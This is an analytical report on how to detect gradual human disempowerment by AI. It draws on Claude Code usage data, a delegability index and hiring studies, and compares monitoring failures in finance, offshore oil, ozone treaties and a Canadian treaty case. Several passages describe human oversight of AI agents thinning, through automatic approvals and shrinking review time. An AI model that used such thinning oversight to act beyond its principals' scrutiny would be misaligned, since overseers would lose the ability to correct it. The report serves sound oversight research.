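Chatbots mostly give advice, while AI agents use tools to do the work themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, users must approve each of its actions.

| Measure | Earlier period or newer users | Later period or experienced users |
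|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |
| Length of the longest turns (top 0.1%) | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
| Human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

Experienced users approve less and more often interrupt the agent during a turn, the stretch of work between its starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from checking every step to intervening when something looks wrong. That is plausible, and in principle it is how a manager treats a trusted employee. Some of the gap between new and experienced users may also arise because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach their 750th session.

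Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Oversight of difficult work therefore depends partly on the agent's judgement about when to ask.

The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over these months, which Anthropic notes is what one would expect while many inexperienced users are joining. An average can stay stable even as individual users delegate more. Suppose a product has 100 users, half of them newcomers who approve everything automatically in 20% of sessions and half of them experienced users who do so in 40%. The average is 30%. A few months later, the newcomers have become experienced and doubled their rate, and 100 new people have joined. Half the users are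 again newcomers, so the average is still 30%, even though 50 people delegate more than before and nobody delegates less. To see the shift, an analyst would have to follow the same people over time.

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed each session's important decisions and attributed them to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but only 20% of those on how to do it. When Claude also made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per instruction, twice as many as when the user kept control of the details.

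The finding that people make 70% of planning decisions is reassuring, but it covers only sessions in which a person took part. It excludes automated use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. If companies fully automate the most routine work they now do in interactive sessions, people could still make 70% of the planning decisions in the remaining sessions while making a much smaller share of all decisions.

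Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents under employees' direct guidance worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. One person can run several agents at once, so the ratio measures activity and is weak evidence of who makes the important choices.

A firm could report most of these figures about itself, such as the share of sessions in which staff approve everything automatically. It is harder to tell whether the firm could still do without the agent. In the February data, only 0.8% of the actions by customers' agents appeared irreversible, but that figure covers individual actions, such as sending an email to a customer. A company might be able to undo every action its agents took last year but still be unable to stop using them.

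### What could be delegated and what has been

All of this data comes from users of one company's products. The Agent Delegability Index in *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) covers work in 146 countries, but it estimates what people could hand to agents rather than what they already have.

The index starts with 18,796 descriptions of tasks from an American database of occupations. Two language models rated each task at one of four levels:

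- at level 0, an agent is of no real use;
- at level 1, a person does the task with AI assistance at each step;
- at level 2, an agent can complete large parts alone, but a person must do at least one essential step or check the result;
- at level 3, an agent can do the whole task, and a person only assigns it and accepts the result.

The models rated the tasks by what publicly available agents could do in October 2026, regardless of what employers do or the law permits. The researchers then weighted the ratings by the number of people in each occupation. They found that 35.2% of the world's working time goes to tasks at level 2 or 3, but only 2.5% to those at level 3. A person rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers, and agreement was high (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

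About 93% of the work that can be delegated still needs a person for some essential part. The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on whether institutions need people, and by this measure they currently do for almost everything. But the essential part may be small, and the index does not measure how much bargaining power it gives the person who does it. A company that needs one employee to check what ten used to produce depends less on its staff than one that needs all ten.

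Delegable work made up 48.7% of employment in rich countries and 22.5% in the poorest, largely because more people in poor countries do physical work. Countries that adopt AI late are therefore less useful for comparison, because the effects of AI will be mixed with those of all the other differences between a farming economy and an office economy.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also compared the index with use of Claude in 101 countries and found a strong correlation (0.86). This shows that countries with more delegable work use Claude more, but not how much of that work they have delegated, because the correlation would be the same if every country used Claude a tenth as much.

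Nobody seems to know how much people delegate to AI. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, use the word "delegation" only when someone adopts an AI system's answer in an important decision with little checking, comparison or thought of their own. They conclude that there is too little evidence to determine how common this is, because most studies ask people whether they use AI, or would be willing to, instead of observing what they do with its answers.

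### The people nobody hired

Total employment is one place where the effects of many separate decisions might show up. In 66 interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. According to Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026), two-thirds said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described anyone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

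New York asks employers about automation on its layoff notices. A similar question could have identified at most two cases among these 58 companies. The other companies that cut back would have had nothing to report, because companies don't file notices about vacancies they never advertised. As Neely observes, a hiring freeze needs no announcement or consultation, and nobody is there to object.

Small reductions in staff can have a large effect on people looking for their first job. Suppose 1,000 employers each have 100 staff and replace the ten who leave every year, hiring beginners for four of those posts. If every employer leaves one of the four beginners' posts empty, its workforce shrinks by 1% without any dismissals, but the total number of first jobs falls by a quarter, from 4,000 to 3,000. None of the employers could name the 1,000 people who missed out, and many of those people would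 never learn why they did.

Anthropic reported such a change in a study of its own workforce, which is unusual for a single employer. Juniors fell from 27% of its technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

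Anthropic as a whole had tripled in size in a year. If its technical staff also tripled while the junior share fell from 21% to 14%, then for every 100 technical employees at the start, 21 of them junior, there would be 300 at the end, 42 of them junior. Anthropic could then have truthfully reported that it employed twice as many juniors as before. A whole economy cannot triple its workforce in a year. If the junior share fell by the same amount in an economy with a constant number of technical workers, a third of the junior jobs would disappear.

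Wider statistics offer weak support for an effect on beginners. Massenkoff and McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, compared the tasks that language models could in theory perform, including 94% of those in computing and mathematical occupations, with the tasks people were actually using Claude for. According to TechInformed's account of the paper, they found no systematic increase in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, but tentative evidence that hiring into those occupations had slowed for people aged 22 to 25.

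McCrory went further in July 2026, arguing that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune (2026) noted the tension between this claim and the warnings of his chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That period has not ended, but by mid-2026 there was no sign of an effect on that scale.

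Both of the economists' findings could be right. Suppose that young people in exposed occupations make up 2% of the labour force, that a tenth of them fail to get the jobs they would otherwise have had, and that half of those find other work or return to education. The effect on that small group would be serious, but the unemployment rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from its ordinary ups and downs.

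However, AI may not be the cause. Employers often cut back on beginners first when business is slow or after hiring too many people, and citing AI makes them look better than citing weak sales. Anthropic interviewed its own customers, who are unlikely to be typical. Comparing occupations exposed to AI with others removes the effects of shocks that hit the whole economy equally, but not those of a slump confined to software. It also removes any effect that AI has had on both groups.

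Officials who survey workers may learn things that layoff notices leave out. In another Anthropic study, people in the most exposed quarter of jobs were three times as likely to mention a threat to their own role as people in the least exposed quarter. But workers may be repeating what they have read about their profession, and a survey would miss people who never entered it.

### Where the next experts will come from

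Cutting junior posts may also weaken people's ability to supervise AI in future. Neely describes a company that decided it no longer needed junior analysts because executives could query its databases themselves with AI. He argues that juniors used to write and defend such queries, and learned from this which results to question.

Judging by Claude Code's records, this kind of knowledge matters. Sessions in which Anthropic rated the user a novice at the task reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% when the user had at least intermediate knowledge. Novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%. Knowledge of the subject, such as accounting or law, helped more than knowledge of programming.

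Each company can plan to hire experienced people whom other companies have trained, but the plan fails if every company relies on it, as with the 1,000 agencies. An employer would see no problem in its own records until it advertised for an expert and found none.

A shortage may not follow. Intermediate users did almost as well as experts, so people may need less training than before to direct an agent well. Universities or the agents themselves might provide some of that training. Companies could also notice the problem and start hiring beginners again, although each would be paying to train people its rivals could then hire away. Anthropic has set up an early-warning system and a scheme for moving staff between roles, but it concluded in a study that measures within a company are not enough to deal with the loss of entry-level jobs across society.

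### More output from the same amount of attention

Local reports look best when they measure output. Wilmers and colleagues found that as agents spread through Anthropic, the company produced more code per person, closed more sales per sales representative and processed more contracts. Code changes per engineer rose fivefold in six months. The researchers also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Like the within-patient comparison for Vioxx, comparing employees with themselves removes fixed differences between people, but employees may adopt tools just when they have more work to do.

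The limit is now how much people can read. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many employees have responded by building tools to monitor agents.

Suppose a team used to write ten changes to a program each week and spent an hour reviewing each one. If agents raise the number to 50 and the total reviewing time stays the same, each change gets 12 minutes. The team can truthfully report that its output has grown fivefold and that a person still reviews every change, but this leaves out the decline in scrutiny. If the team keeps spending an hour on each change, it will release no more than before and add 40 changes to its backlog each week.

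Counting code changes cannot show which of these has happened. That would require knowing how much software reached users and whether they wanted it, and the company has only part of that information. Sales figures have the same limitation, because a firm that reports higher sales per employee may only be taking customers from rivals that have not yet adopted agents.

A team may be right to give routine changes less attention. For the hypothesis, faster work counts as a loss of influence only if it leaves people without enough time or understanding to refuse a change. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno similarly argue that, in human oversight generally, a person who quickly endorses whatever the machine proposes is formally in control but may have no real opportunity to contest it.

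### Better individual work that is more alike

Variety can only be seen by comparing many pieces of work. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno summarise 2024 experiments by Doshi and Hauser, Padmakumar and He, and Anderson and colleagues. They report that generative AI could raise the quality or novelty of one person's work, but that stories and ideas from people who had used the same model were more alike than those from people who had not.

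To see how strong this effect could be, suppose writers choose equally among ten themes. Two random stories will share a theme 10% of the time. Now suppose half the writers accept an AI system's suggestion, which is always the same theme, and the rest choose as before. That theme will appear in 55% of stories and each of the others in 5%, so the chance that two stories match rises to about 33%. Every writer who took the suggestion may still have written a better story than they would have alone, and readers who saw only one story would have no reason to complain.

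A writer could not report this change, but a magazine editor with hundreds of submissions might spot it. The company behind the model could also spot it by counting how often the model gave different people the same idea. Neither would know whether writers elsewhere, using other models, were converging too.

Experiments of this kind may exaggerate the effect because participants typically get the same task and the same tool, whereas people in ordinary life bring different questions, and often different models, to their work. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that personalised systems, or models from different cultures, could weaken the tendency towards sameness. They add that AI could increase variety by giving people information and expertise they previously lacked. They say researchers still have to test whether advice from a few models reduces the variety of real decisions, as the theory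 of algorithmic monoculture would predict.

Outside the laboratory, researchers have found that words typical of language models have become more common in academic writing and even in speech on podcasts. Using these words isn't delegation, and copying a word from a chatbot may be no more significant than copying one from television. But the finding shows that a diffuse influence can be measured without anyone reporting it, if there is a record of how people spoke before.

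Such records will become harder to replace. AI companies can keep AI-written text out of their training data, but Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that this does not restore what people would have written if they had never used AI. Similarly, anyone who starts measuring AI's influence on society now can no longer collect a new sample from a population that AI has not affected, and will have to work with texts, recordings and surveys that others made earlier for other purposes.

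## How have reporting regimes in other fields fared against slow, system-wide decline?

Reporting regimes in other fields have a mixed record against slow, system-wide decline. The EU's financial supervisors checked banks one by one and missed a danger that had built up across them. In Norway's offshore oil industry, national safety figures improved over a decade while individual platforms came close to disaster. Scientists measured the air instead of relying on what countries reported, and discovered that somebody was making a banned chemical. In Canada, a court found that a province had broken a treaty by approving industrial projects one at a time.

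These fields are useful comparisons because they have longer records than AI does. But four cases are too few to show how often such regimes succeed, and any list of known declines leaves out those that nobody noticed.

### Financial supervision in the EU before 2008

In May 2007, two months before the financial crisis began, Sabel and Zeitlin classed the EU's financial supervision as an experimentalist regime. Under this regime, which the EU had been building since 2001, EU institutions agreed on broad principles and national supervisors applied them to their own countries' banks, insurers and markets. Committees of these supervisors issued guidelines and were meant to conduct peer reviews. Sabel and Zeitlin saw this as a rare case of governments reforming regulation before a disaster forced them to. They noted several problems, including overly detailed rules and the possible dominance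 of large states and the financial industry, but did not mention a danger shared by all the banks.

Supervisors relied partly on each bank's capital ratio, which compares the bank's own money with its loans and investments. A bank with €8 billion of capital and €100 billion of assets has a ratio of 8%, if we ignore the extra weight the rules gave to riskier assets. If rising prices add €2 billion to the value of those assets, the bank has €10 billion of capital and can expand to €125 billion of assets while still reporting 8%. If every bank does the same, the extra lending pushes prices up further and produces the next round of profits, while the reported ratio stays at 8%.

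The de Larosière Group, a panel of eight experts who reported to the European Commission in February 2009, described this process. It also found that the rules required too little capital for trading, where much of the risk lay. Many institutions held assets worth more than 30 times their capital, and some held up to 60 times. At 60 times, a 1.7% fall in the value of the assets wipes out the capital.

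The Group thought the most important system-wide risk came from many institutions being exposed to the same dangers. Suppose 20 banks each have €4 billion of capital and €100 billion of assets, including €40 billion of similar mortgage securities. If one bank sells its securities, the price hardly moves and the bank is safer. If all 20 try to sell and the price falls by 10%, each loses €4 billion, which is all its capital. Any one bank's supervisor could reasonably have approved its plan to sell in an emergency, just as an inspector could have approved any one hospital's ambulance contract.

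Banks had also packaged their loans into securities and sold them to other investors, supposedly to spread the risk. The Group concluded that nobody could verify whether the risk had spread or had become concentrated again in a less visible part of the system.

People learned of the danger through the damage it caused. Losses on American mortgages began to disrupt credit markets in July 2007, and in autumn 2008 banks almost stopped lending to one another. By early 2009, banks and insurers had written off more than €1 trillion.

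In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II asked at the London School of Economics why nobody had noticed the financial crisis coming. Besley and Hennessy (2009) answered her in *The Global Financial Crisis*, after a discussion among economists, officials and bankers at the British Academy. They wrote that one large British bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers, but that such people mostly assessed particular loans or financial products. "Everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly on its own merit," they wrote. The danger lay in the connections between those jobs, and no single authority had jurisdiction over them.

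Their letter also says that many people did foresee a crisis, though not its timing or form. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, and the Bank of England both warned repeatedly that markets were underpricing risk. Detection was therefore only part of the failure. Some economists could see that credit and house prices were growing dangerously fast, and supervisors knew a good deal about individual banks, but they did not combine this knowledge to work out which banks would fail together. The de Larosière Group adds that most warnings were feeble and that there was no mechanism for acting on them.

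A defender of experimentalism could reply, with good evidence, that this regime was too young and too badly run to be a fair test. The de Larosière Group called the peer reviews "embryonic" and found that the committees had too little staff and money to do many of them. Supervisors often would not discuss their own banks' weaknesses frankly with colleagues abroad. When Icelandic banks opened branches in other countries, the authorities there had no effective way to challenge Iceland's supervisors.

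Spain was stricter than its neighbours about risks that banks kept off their balance sheets, and it made banks build up reserves in good years. The Group thought these reserves had cushioned Spanish banks when the crisis broke. A better-funded peer review might have spread the idea to other countries.

This reply explains why weak supervisors went uncorrected, but not fully why they all missed the same danger. The Group found the same excessive attention to individual firms in other parts of the world, where the EU's new committees had no role. Even Spain, the best model for others, had one of Europe's housing bubbles, and from 2012 it borrowed about €41 billion from the euro area to rescue its banks. A mature peer review would probably have made the crisis milder, but somebody would still have had to add up banks' holdings to reveal how many held similar securities.

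The financial crash closely resembles gradual disempowerment in some respects. Banks handed judgements about risk to computer models and credit rating agencies, and their boards often did not understand the results. Each step looked profitable and safe. But analysts can add up financial exposures in a common unit, money, and the hidden weakness in finance ended in a crash that nobody could overlook. An erosion of human influence might never produce a crash. The EU created a body to watch the financial system as a whole only after the crash had shown the need for one.

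### Norway's improving figures and its near misses

Norwegian offshore oil shows the opposite pattern, because there the national total was reassuring and local events revealed the danger.

In the late 1990s Norway's oil workers' unions claimed that safety was as bad as in the 1970s, while managers claimed it had never been better. In *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas*, Vinnem (2025), who helped develop the method, describes how the regulator settled the dispute by pooling data from all the companies and publishing the results every year from 2001. Both sides quickly accepted the figures.

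Major offshore accidents are too rare to show a trend. Norway's last rig disaster was in 1980, when the *Alexander L. Kielland* capsized and killed 123 people. The regulator therefore counts events that could have led to a major accident, such as gas leaks, ships on a collision course and "kicks", in which gas or fluid suddenly enters a well. These events fell from about 100 a year just after 2000 to fewer than 40 by 2013. Serious leaks of oil or gas fell from about 40 a year to six in 2012, despite a temporary rise after 2008.

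During those same years, two platforms nearly blew up. Gas escaped from a well at Snorre A in November 2004, and in May 2010 gas rose to the deck of Gullfaks C while a crew was working on a well. Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen (2015) write in *Regulation under Uncertainty* that the second incident would have been catastrophic if the wind had not dispersed the gas. The regulator also thought that only chance had prevented a major accident, according to the BBC's *'Chance' saved Norway's Statoil well from blast*. A gas kick in the same well 19 days earlier had been a clear warning, but those responsible ignored it, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *Uncontrolled Gas on Gullfaks C*.

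Sabel and colleagues found the resemblance between the two incidents more worrying than either incident alone. In both, communication had failed within the oil company Statoil and between Statoil and its contractors. The national leak figures had not shown that the company was failing to learn.

They give several reasons. The regulator dealt with each oil company separately, although contractors and specialist suppliers were doing more and more of the work. It also relied on estimates based on past equipment failures, which omit organisational mistakes and may not apply to new conditions. The Gulf of Mexico, for example, had 50,000 offshore wells, but only 41 were high-pressure, high-temperature wells like the one that destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010. After one blowout, an analyst could put the risk at 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 41, depending on which wells she thought comparable. Including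 more wells makes the estimate more precise, but it may then not apply to the type of well being assessed.

A count of events can also fall while the danger rises. Suppose one year has 100 minor leaks, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing ten people. The expected number of deaths is 100 × 0.001 × 10, or 1. The next year has 40 events, of which 39 are the same kind of minor leak and one is a gas escape with a 1 in 20 chance of killing 100 people. The expected number of deaths rises to 5.39, with 0.39 from the leaks and 5 from the escape.

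Norway's regulator weights each event in its main indicator by the deaths it could have caused, then divides the total by the hours worked, so a near miss like the one at Gullfaks C does affect the indicator. Because a few severe events can make the indicator jump from year to year, the regulator also publishes a three-year average. The weights are based on what analysts expect from each type of event, so the indicator can show that a platform nearly exploded, but not that it did so for the same reasons as another platform six years earlier. Investigators had to compare the two cases to find that out.

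The Norwegian case only partly supports local reports over pooled ones, because pooling also revealed hidden dangers. In 2006 the regulator surveyed wells at seven companies and found faults in 18% of the barriers between the wells and the surrounding rock. The industry association later studied 33 leaks that companies had investigated thoroughly. Manual work had caused about 60% of them, and equipment failure only about 20%. Most of the errors in manual work were made while preparing for it, for instance by using an out-of-date drawing. A company with two or three leaks of its own could hardly have found that pattern.

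Recent figures are also mixed. The regulator, now called Havtil, reported that its overall indicator improved again in 2025 and that the long-term trend was positive. But the backlog of preventive maintenance on permanent installations nearly doubled in a year, and more than 40% of workers thought inadequate maintenance had made them less safe. Companies also spent more hours on maintenance than before, so the backlog may partly reflect an unusually busy period. It could be temporary, or the industry could be using up a margin of safety that its accident figures do not measure.

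An agency's error rate measures how well its decisions are turning out now, and it may stay low for years after officials have lost the ability to take over from an AI system. That ability is a safeguard, like a safety valve. Sabel and colleagues cite a 2005 fire at BP's Texas City refinery that killed 15 people. Investigators said the refinery's very low rate of personal injuries had given BP a misleading picture of the risk of a major accident.

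An agency could also have near misses, such as a day when its AI system failed and the only official who knew the old procedure happened to be at work. Reports of such days might be more informative than 20 years of error rates. But an agency whose AI system never failed would have no such days to report, whereas gas leaks occur on an oil platform whether or not anyone is looking for them.

### The chemical that nobody reported

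Under the Montreal Protocol, countries reported close to zero production of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, from 2006 onward. The worldwide ban on making CFCs for such uses took full effect in 2010. An official who relied on the countries' reports would have considered the problem solved.

Atmospheric measurements showed otherwise. CFC-11 lasts about 57.5 years on average before chemical reactions in the upper atmosphere destroy it. If all emissions stopped, its concentration would fall by roughly 1/57.5, or 1.7%, a year. A slower fall means CFC-11 is still being emitted. From 2002 to 2012 the concentration fell by 0.85% a year. Some emissions were expected, because old foam in buildings and refrigerators leaks. But Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that by 2015 to 2017 the concentration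 was falling by only 0.4% a year.

"An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11" (2018) estimated that emissions of the gas had risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016. The increase was 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about 25%. The concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere kept falling throughout, so a monitor that checked only whether it was falling would have missed the rise in emissions.

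Montzka and colleagues thought it improbable that old foam, the obvious innocent explanation, was responsible for the extra emissions. Old products still contained about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2008, and the extra emissions were less than 1% of that. But the proportion leaking from foam each year would have had to double in 15 years, which they doubted partly because emissions in the United States, which has many old buildings, appeared to be falling.

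Changes in upper-atmosphere winds, which could have slowed the destruction of CFC-11, were harder to rule out. The researchers' simulations suggested that these changes might account for as much as half of the estimated increase in emissions. Two further measurements supported the conclusion that emissions had risen. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%, which the simulations could reproduce only by adding emissions in the north. And from 2013, autumn air samples at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii that were high in CFC-11 were also high in industrial chemicals from eastern Asia, a connection that had not appeared before.

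Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, much closer to the source, allowed scientists to narrow the search. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, a later study of a related chemical, says that eastern China accounted for about 60% of the increase in CFC-11 emissions and that the CFC-11 probably came from production that violated the Protocol. China's government stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their level before the rise. Some of the emissions remain unexplained, though the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) says scientists have found the source region for at least half.

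*Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, a review of the treaty, calls the quick detection an important scientific success. That seems right for a gas that lasts for decades, although about six years passed between the start of the rise and the first published report of it. Scientists were already puzzled before 2012, because the concentration should have been falling faster as the old foam ran out. If unreported production had already begun in those years, a baseline drawn from 2002–2012 would have included its emissions as normal. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* points out that uncertainty about leaks from old equipment makes illicit emissions hard to estimate.

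The same treaty also shows how a decline can develop without cheating. It still lets companies make ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients for other products, because these uses were expected to release very little. Countries must report the amounts, but the treaty does not limit them (Reimann et al., 2026). Earlier projections assumed that 0.5% would escape, whereas the new study puts the figure at 3.6%, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. Without further measures, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by six to 11 years.

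Suppose a country accurately reports making 100,000 tonnes for permitted uses. An official who assumes a 0.5% leak will calculate emissions of 500 tonnes, when the real figure may be 3,600. Accurate reports would not correct the error in the assumed leak rate. Similarly, a central office could know exactly how many decisions each agency had delegated and still misjudge how much influence people lost with each one.

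The ozone case shows that an outside measurement can expose a change missing from every local report. But this approach would be hard to use for human influence. The atmosphere mixes emissions from every country, so a few stations can measure the total without anyone's cooperation, whereas human influence does not collect in one place where a scientist could sample it.

### Permits that added up to a broken treaty

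In *Yahey v British Columbia* (2021), the Supreme Court of British Columbia had to judge the combined effect of many decisions officials had made one at a time. The case concerned the Blueberry River First Nations, an Indigenous community in the northeast of the province whose ancestors joined a treaty with the Crown in 1900. The treaty protected their right to hunt, fish and trap, but allowed the government to take up land "from time to time" for mining, logging and settlement.

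The province used that power repeatedly, approving wells, pipelines, roads and logging. These permits divided information in much the same way as the reports of an experimentalist regime. Officials usually considered each project separately, and any one road or well affected only a small part of an area of about 38,000 square kilometres.

By the time of the trial, 85% of that area was within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance, and 91% was within 500 metres. These figures include land near a disturbance as well as land that companies had cleared. A road one kilometre long and ten metres wide occupies one hectare, but the road and the land within 250 metres on either side cover 51 hectares. An official who counts cleared land and a hunter who finds that animals avoid roads can therefore give very different accounts of the same project, and both may be accurate.

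The community could see the change and had complained about it for years, but they struggled to get a court to rule on it as a whole. After suing in 2015, they asked a judge to stop the province from selling 15 logging licences before the trial. He refused, saying that a court should consider any general halt to development openly instead of project by project. They then asked for a broader order and lost again in 2017.

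The community won at trial. The province had argued, in effect, that it would breach the treaty only if no meaningful ability to hunt, fish and trap remained. Justice Emily Burke rejected that test and asked whether the province had significantly or meaningfully diminished the community's rights. She found that it had, and that it issued permits without an adequate process for considering cumulative effects. The province had known of the community's concerns for at least a decade.

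The court declared that the province could no longer authorise activities that added to the breach. It suspended this part of the order for six months so that the two sides could negotiate a way to assess and manage cumulative effects. The province did not appeal, and in January 2023 the two sides reached an agreement that included a C$200 million fund to restore land and a yearly limit of 750 hectares on new disturbance from oil and gas. The limit resembles a tolerance, but it restricts development directly instead of triggering a review. Officials considering a new well now have to check how much of the year's total is left.

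This case is closer in subject matter to gradual disempowerment than the other three. Many lawful steps had together removed the community's practical ability to live in a certain way, while its formal right to hunt remained in force. The judge's choice of test is also relevant, because a society that waits until people have no meaningful influence left may be unable to restore it. A test of significant reduction allows an earlier response.

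But the comparison is limited because industrial disturbance is visible on a map, and the community had a treaty that set out what it was entitled to keep. Most of the people who bore the losses also did not profit, so they had a strong reason to object. With AI, the person who delegates a decision often benefits and may not want anyone to stop it.

### What separated detection from failure

Where declines were detected, there was a measure of the whole system that did not depend on local reports. The concentration of CFC-11 could be measured regardless of what factories declared, and disturbance could be mapped regardless of what officials had concluded about each permit. The hospital admissions that could have revealed the harm from Vioxx were also recorded whether or not doctors suspected the drug. Norway's data are only partly independent. Companies supply most of them, but the regulator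 also surveys offshore workers, who can contradict their employers. That check is imperfect, since only 19% of the workers who received the questionnaire in 2023 returned it.

Europe's supervisors had statistics on the whole economy, but these measured credit growth, not how far banks were exposed to the same risks. An independent total is therefore useful only if it measures the problem it is meant to detect.

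A fixed baseline mattered too. Burke compared the community's situation with what the treaty had promised in 1900, not with the year before. Norway has kept its reporting almost unchanged since 2001, so readers can compare one decade with another. Banks' capital ratios, by contrast, stayed level while the banks grew. Comparison with a fixed year would have looked more alarming. For example, high-risk "subprime" mortgage lending in the United States rose from $180 billion in 2001 to $625 billion in 2005, according to the de Larosière Group. But a baseline has to be set before the decline, or at least early in it, and somebody has to defend it against the argument that times have changed.

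Someone also had to have the right to raise the alarm. Scientists could publish their measurements of CFC-11 without permission from the countries those measurements implicated. The Blueberry River First Nations could take the province to court. Since 1977, Norwegian workers have had the right to stop work when there is immediate danger, without being liable for the cost. The Bank for International Settlements could warn about the financial system, but nobody was obliged to respond. Warnings can also be ignored much closer to the danger, as one was at Gullfaks C.

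These conditions did not guarantee early detection. By the time the court ruled, little of the land was far from industry, and the rise in CFC-11 had lasted for years before anyone published it. Four cases cannot prove that all three conditions are necessary, but they do suggest where an erosion of human influence would be hardest to catch. Some people already have a legal right to request human review of a particular decision about them. But a citizen who believed that officials across government could no longer overrule their AI systems would have no treaty to cite, and might have no court that would hear the case.

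## What would have to be reported, and how combined, to show cumulative delegation and dependence?

To show cumulative delegation, local units would have to report what share of their important decisions AI systems make, using the same definition of "important" every year. To show dependence, they would also have to report which suppliers they rely on and demonstrate what their staff could still do without AI. Financial firms in the European Union already report some of this. But counting the tasks AI does can't settle whether people have lost influence, because using AI can also increase their influence.

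### Indicators of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest what to measure in the economy, culture and the state, and in the links between them.

| Area | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of national income; AI's share, counted separately from labour and capital; the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make; AI spending that nobody supervises; the division of wealth between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people |
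| Culture | The share of popular content that people mainly created; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; AI models' ability to persuade, to stir emotions and to invent ideologies |
| State | The complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can understand it; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security services; how well elections and other democratic means still change outcomes |
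| Links | AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation; early signs that changes in one area are reinforcing changes in another |

Labour's share of income has the best historical record. In the United States it has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, which gives investigators a baseline from before AI. Statisticians can also calculate it without asking firms about their use of AI. A long fall to 40% would be hard to miss, but it could have other causes, such as rising rents or monopoly profits. Labour's share also measures what people earn, not which decisions they can contest or reverse.

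AI's own share is harder to define. Suppose an insurer pays an AI supplier €1 million a year and saves €10 million in wages. The accounts would show €1 million of income at the supplier and €9 million of extra profit at the insurer. Statisticians would have to decide whether AI's share was €1 million or €10 million.

Links between areas are hard to trace because different organisations hold the data. When a government consults the public on new AI rules, companies may use AI to write their submissions, and the ministry may use AI to summarise them. Each knows only about its own use of AI. An investigator would need information from both to work out how much of the exchange any person had read.

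Kulveit and colleagues admit that many of these systems lack an external reference point to measure against. They also leave open how to distinguish AI that strengthens people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and where the tipping points lie.

A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, already gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society, together with related news. It presents them as a way to monitor gradual disempowerment. But a rise in these indicators could mean that people are losing influence or only that they have found a useful tool.

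### When using more AI gives people more influence

Against many of the proposed measures, the forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that people would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense if everybody used AI to write all their code, and that many would be glad of the help. One reply compares AI with a musical instrument. A piano lets a composer write music that nobody could compose by voice alone. Software that edits sound waves directly can produce any sound, but it doesn't empower a composer in the same way.

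The post recommends combining figures on AI use with other evidence, such as interviews with the people who use it. It also offers several tests of whether those people still have influence.

One thing to report is whether officials can predict what an AI system will do with a given case, as someone who understands the system should be able to. An inspector could check this with 50 real files. Prediction is only part of influence, though, since a claimant may correctly predict that the system will refuse her and still be unable to do anything about it.

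Control is closer to what matters. The post's example is an artist who can realise a particular vision, whereas it describes prompting current AI systems as more like choosing from what they produce. It also suggests trying formal definitions of power from research on AI agents. Roughly, these definitions score a person's position by how well they could achieve a range of goals from there if they always took the best available action. To calculate this score, an analyst would need a list of goals, a weight for each, and a model of where every action leads.

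The choice of weights can reverse the result. Suppose a benefits claimant has four possible goals: quick payment, an explanation, the correction of a mistake, or the reversal of a decision. Human officials can give her everything except quick payment, while an automated office can give her only quick payment. If the four goals count equally, automation cuts her score from 75% to 25%. If quick payment counts for 70% and the others for 10% each, automation raises her score from 30% to 70%.

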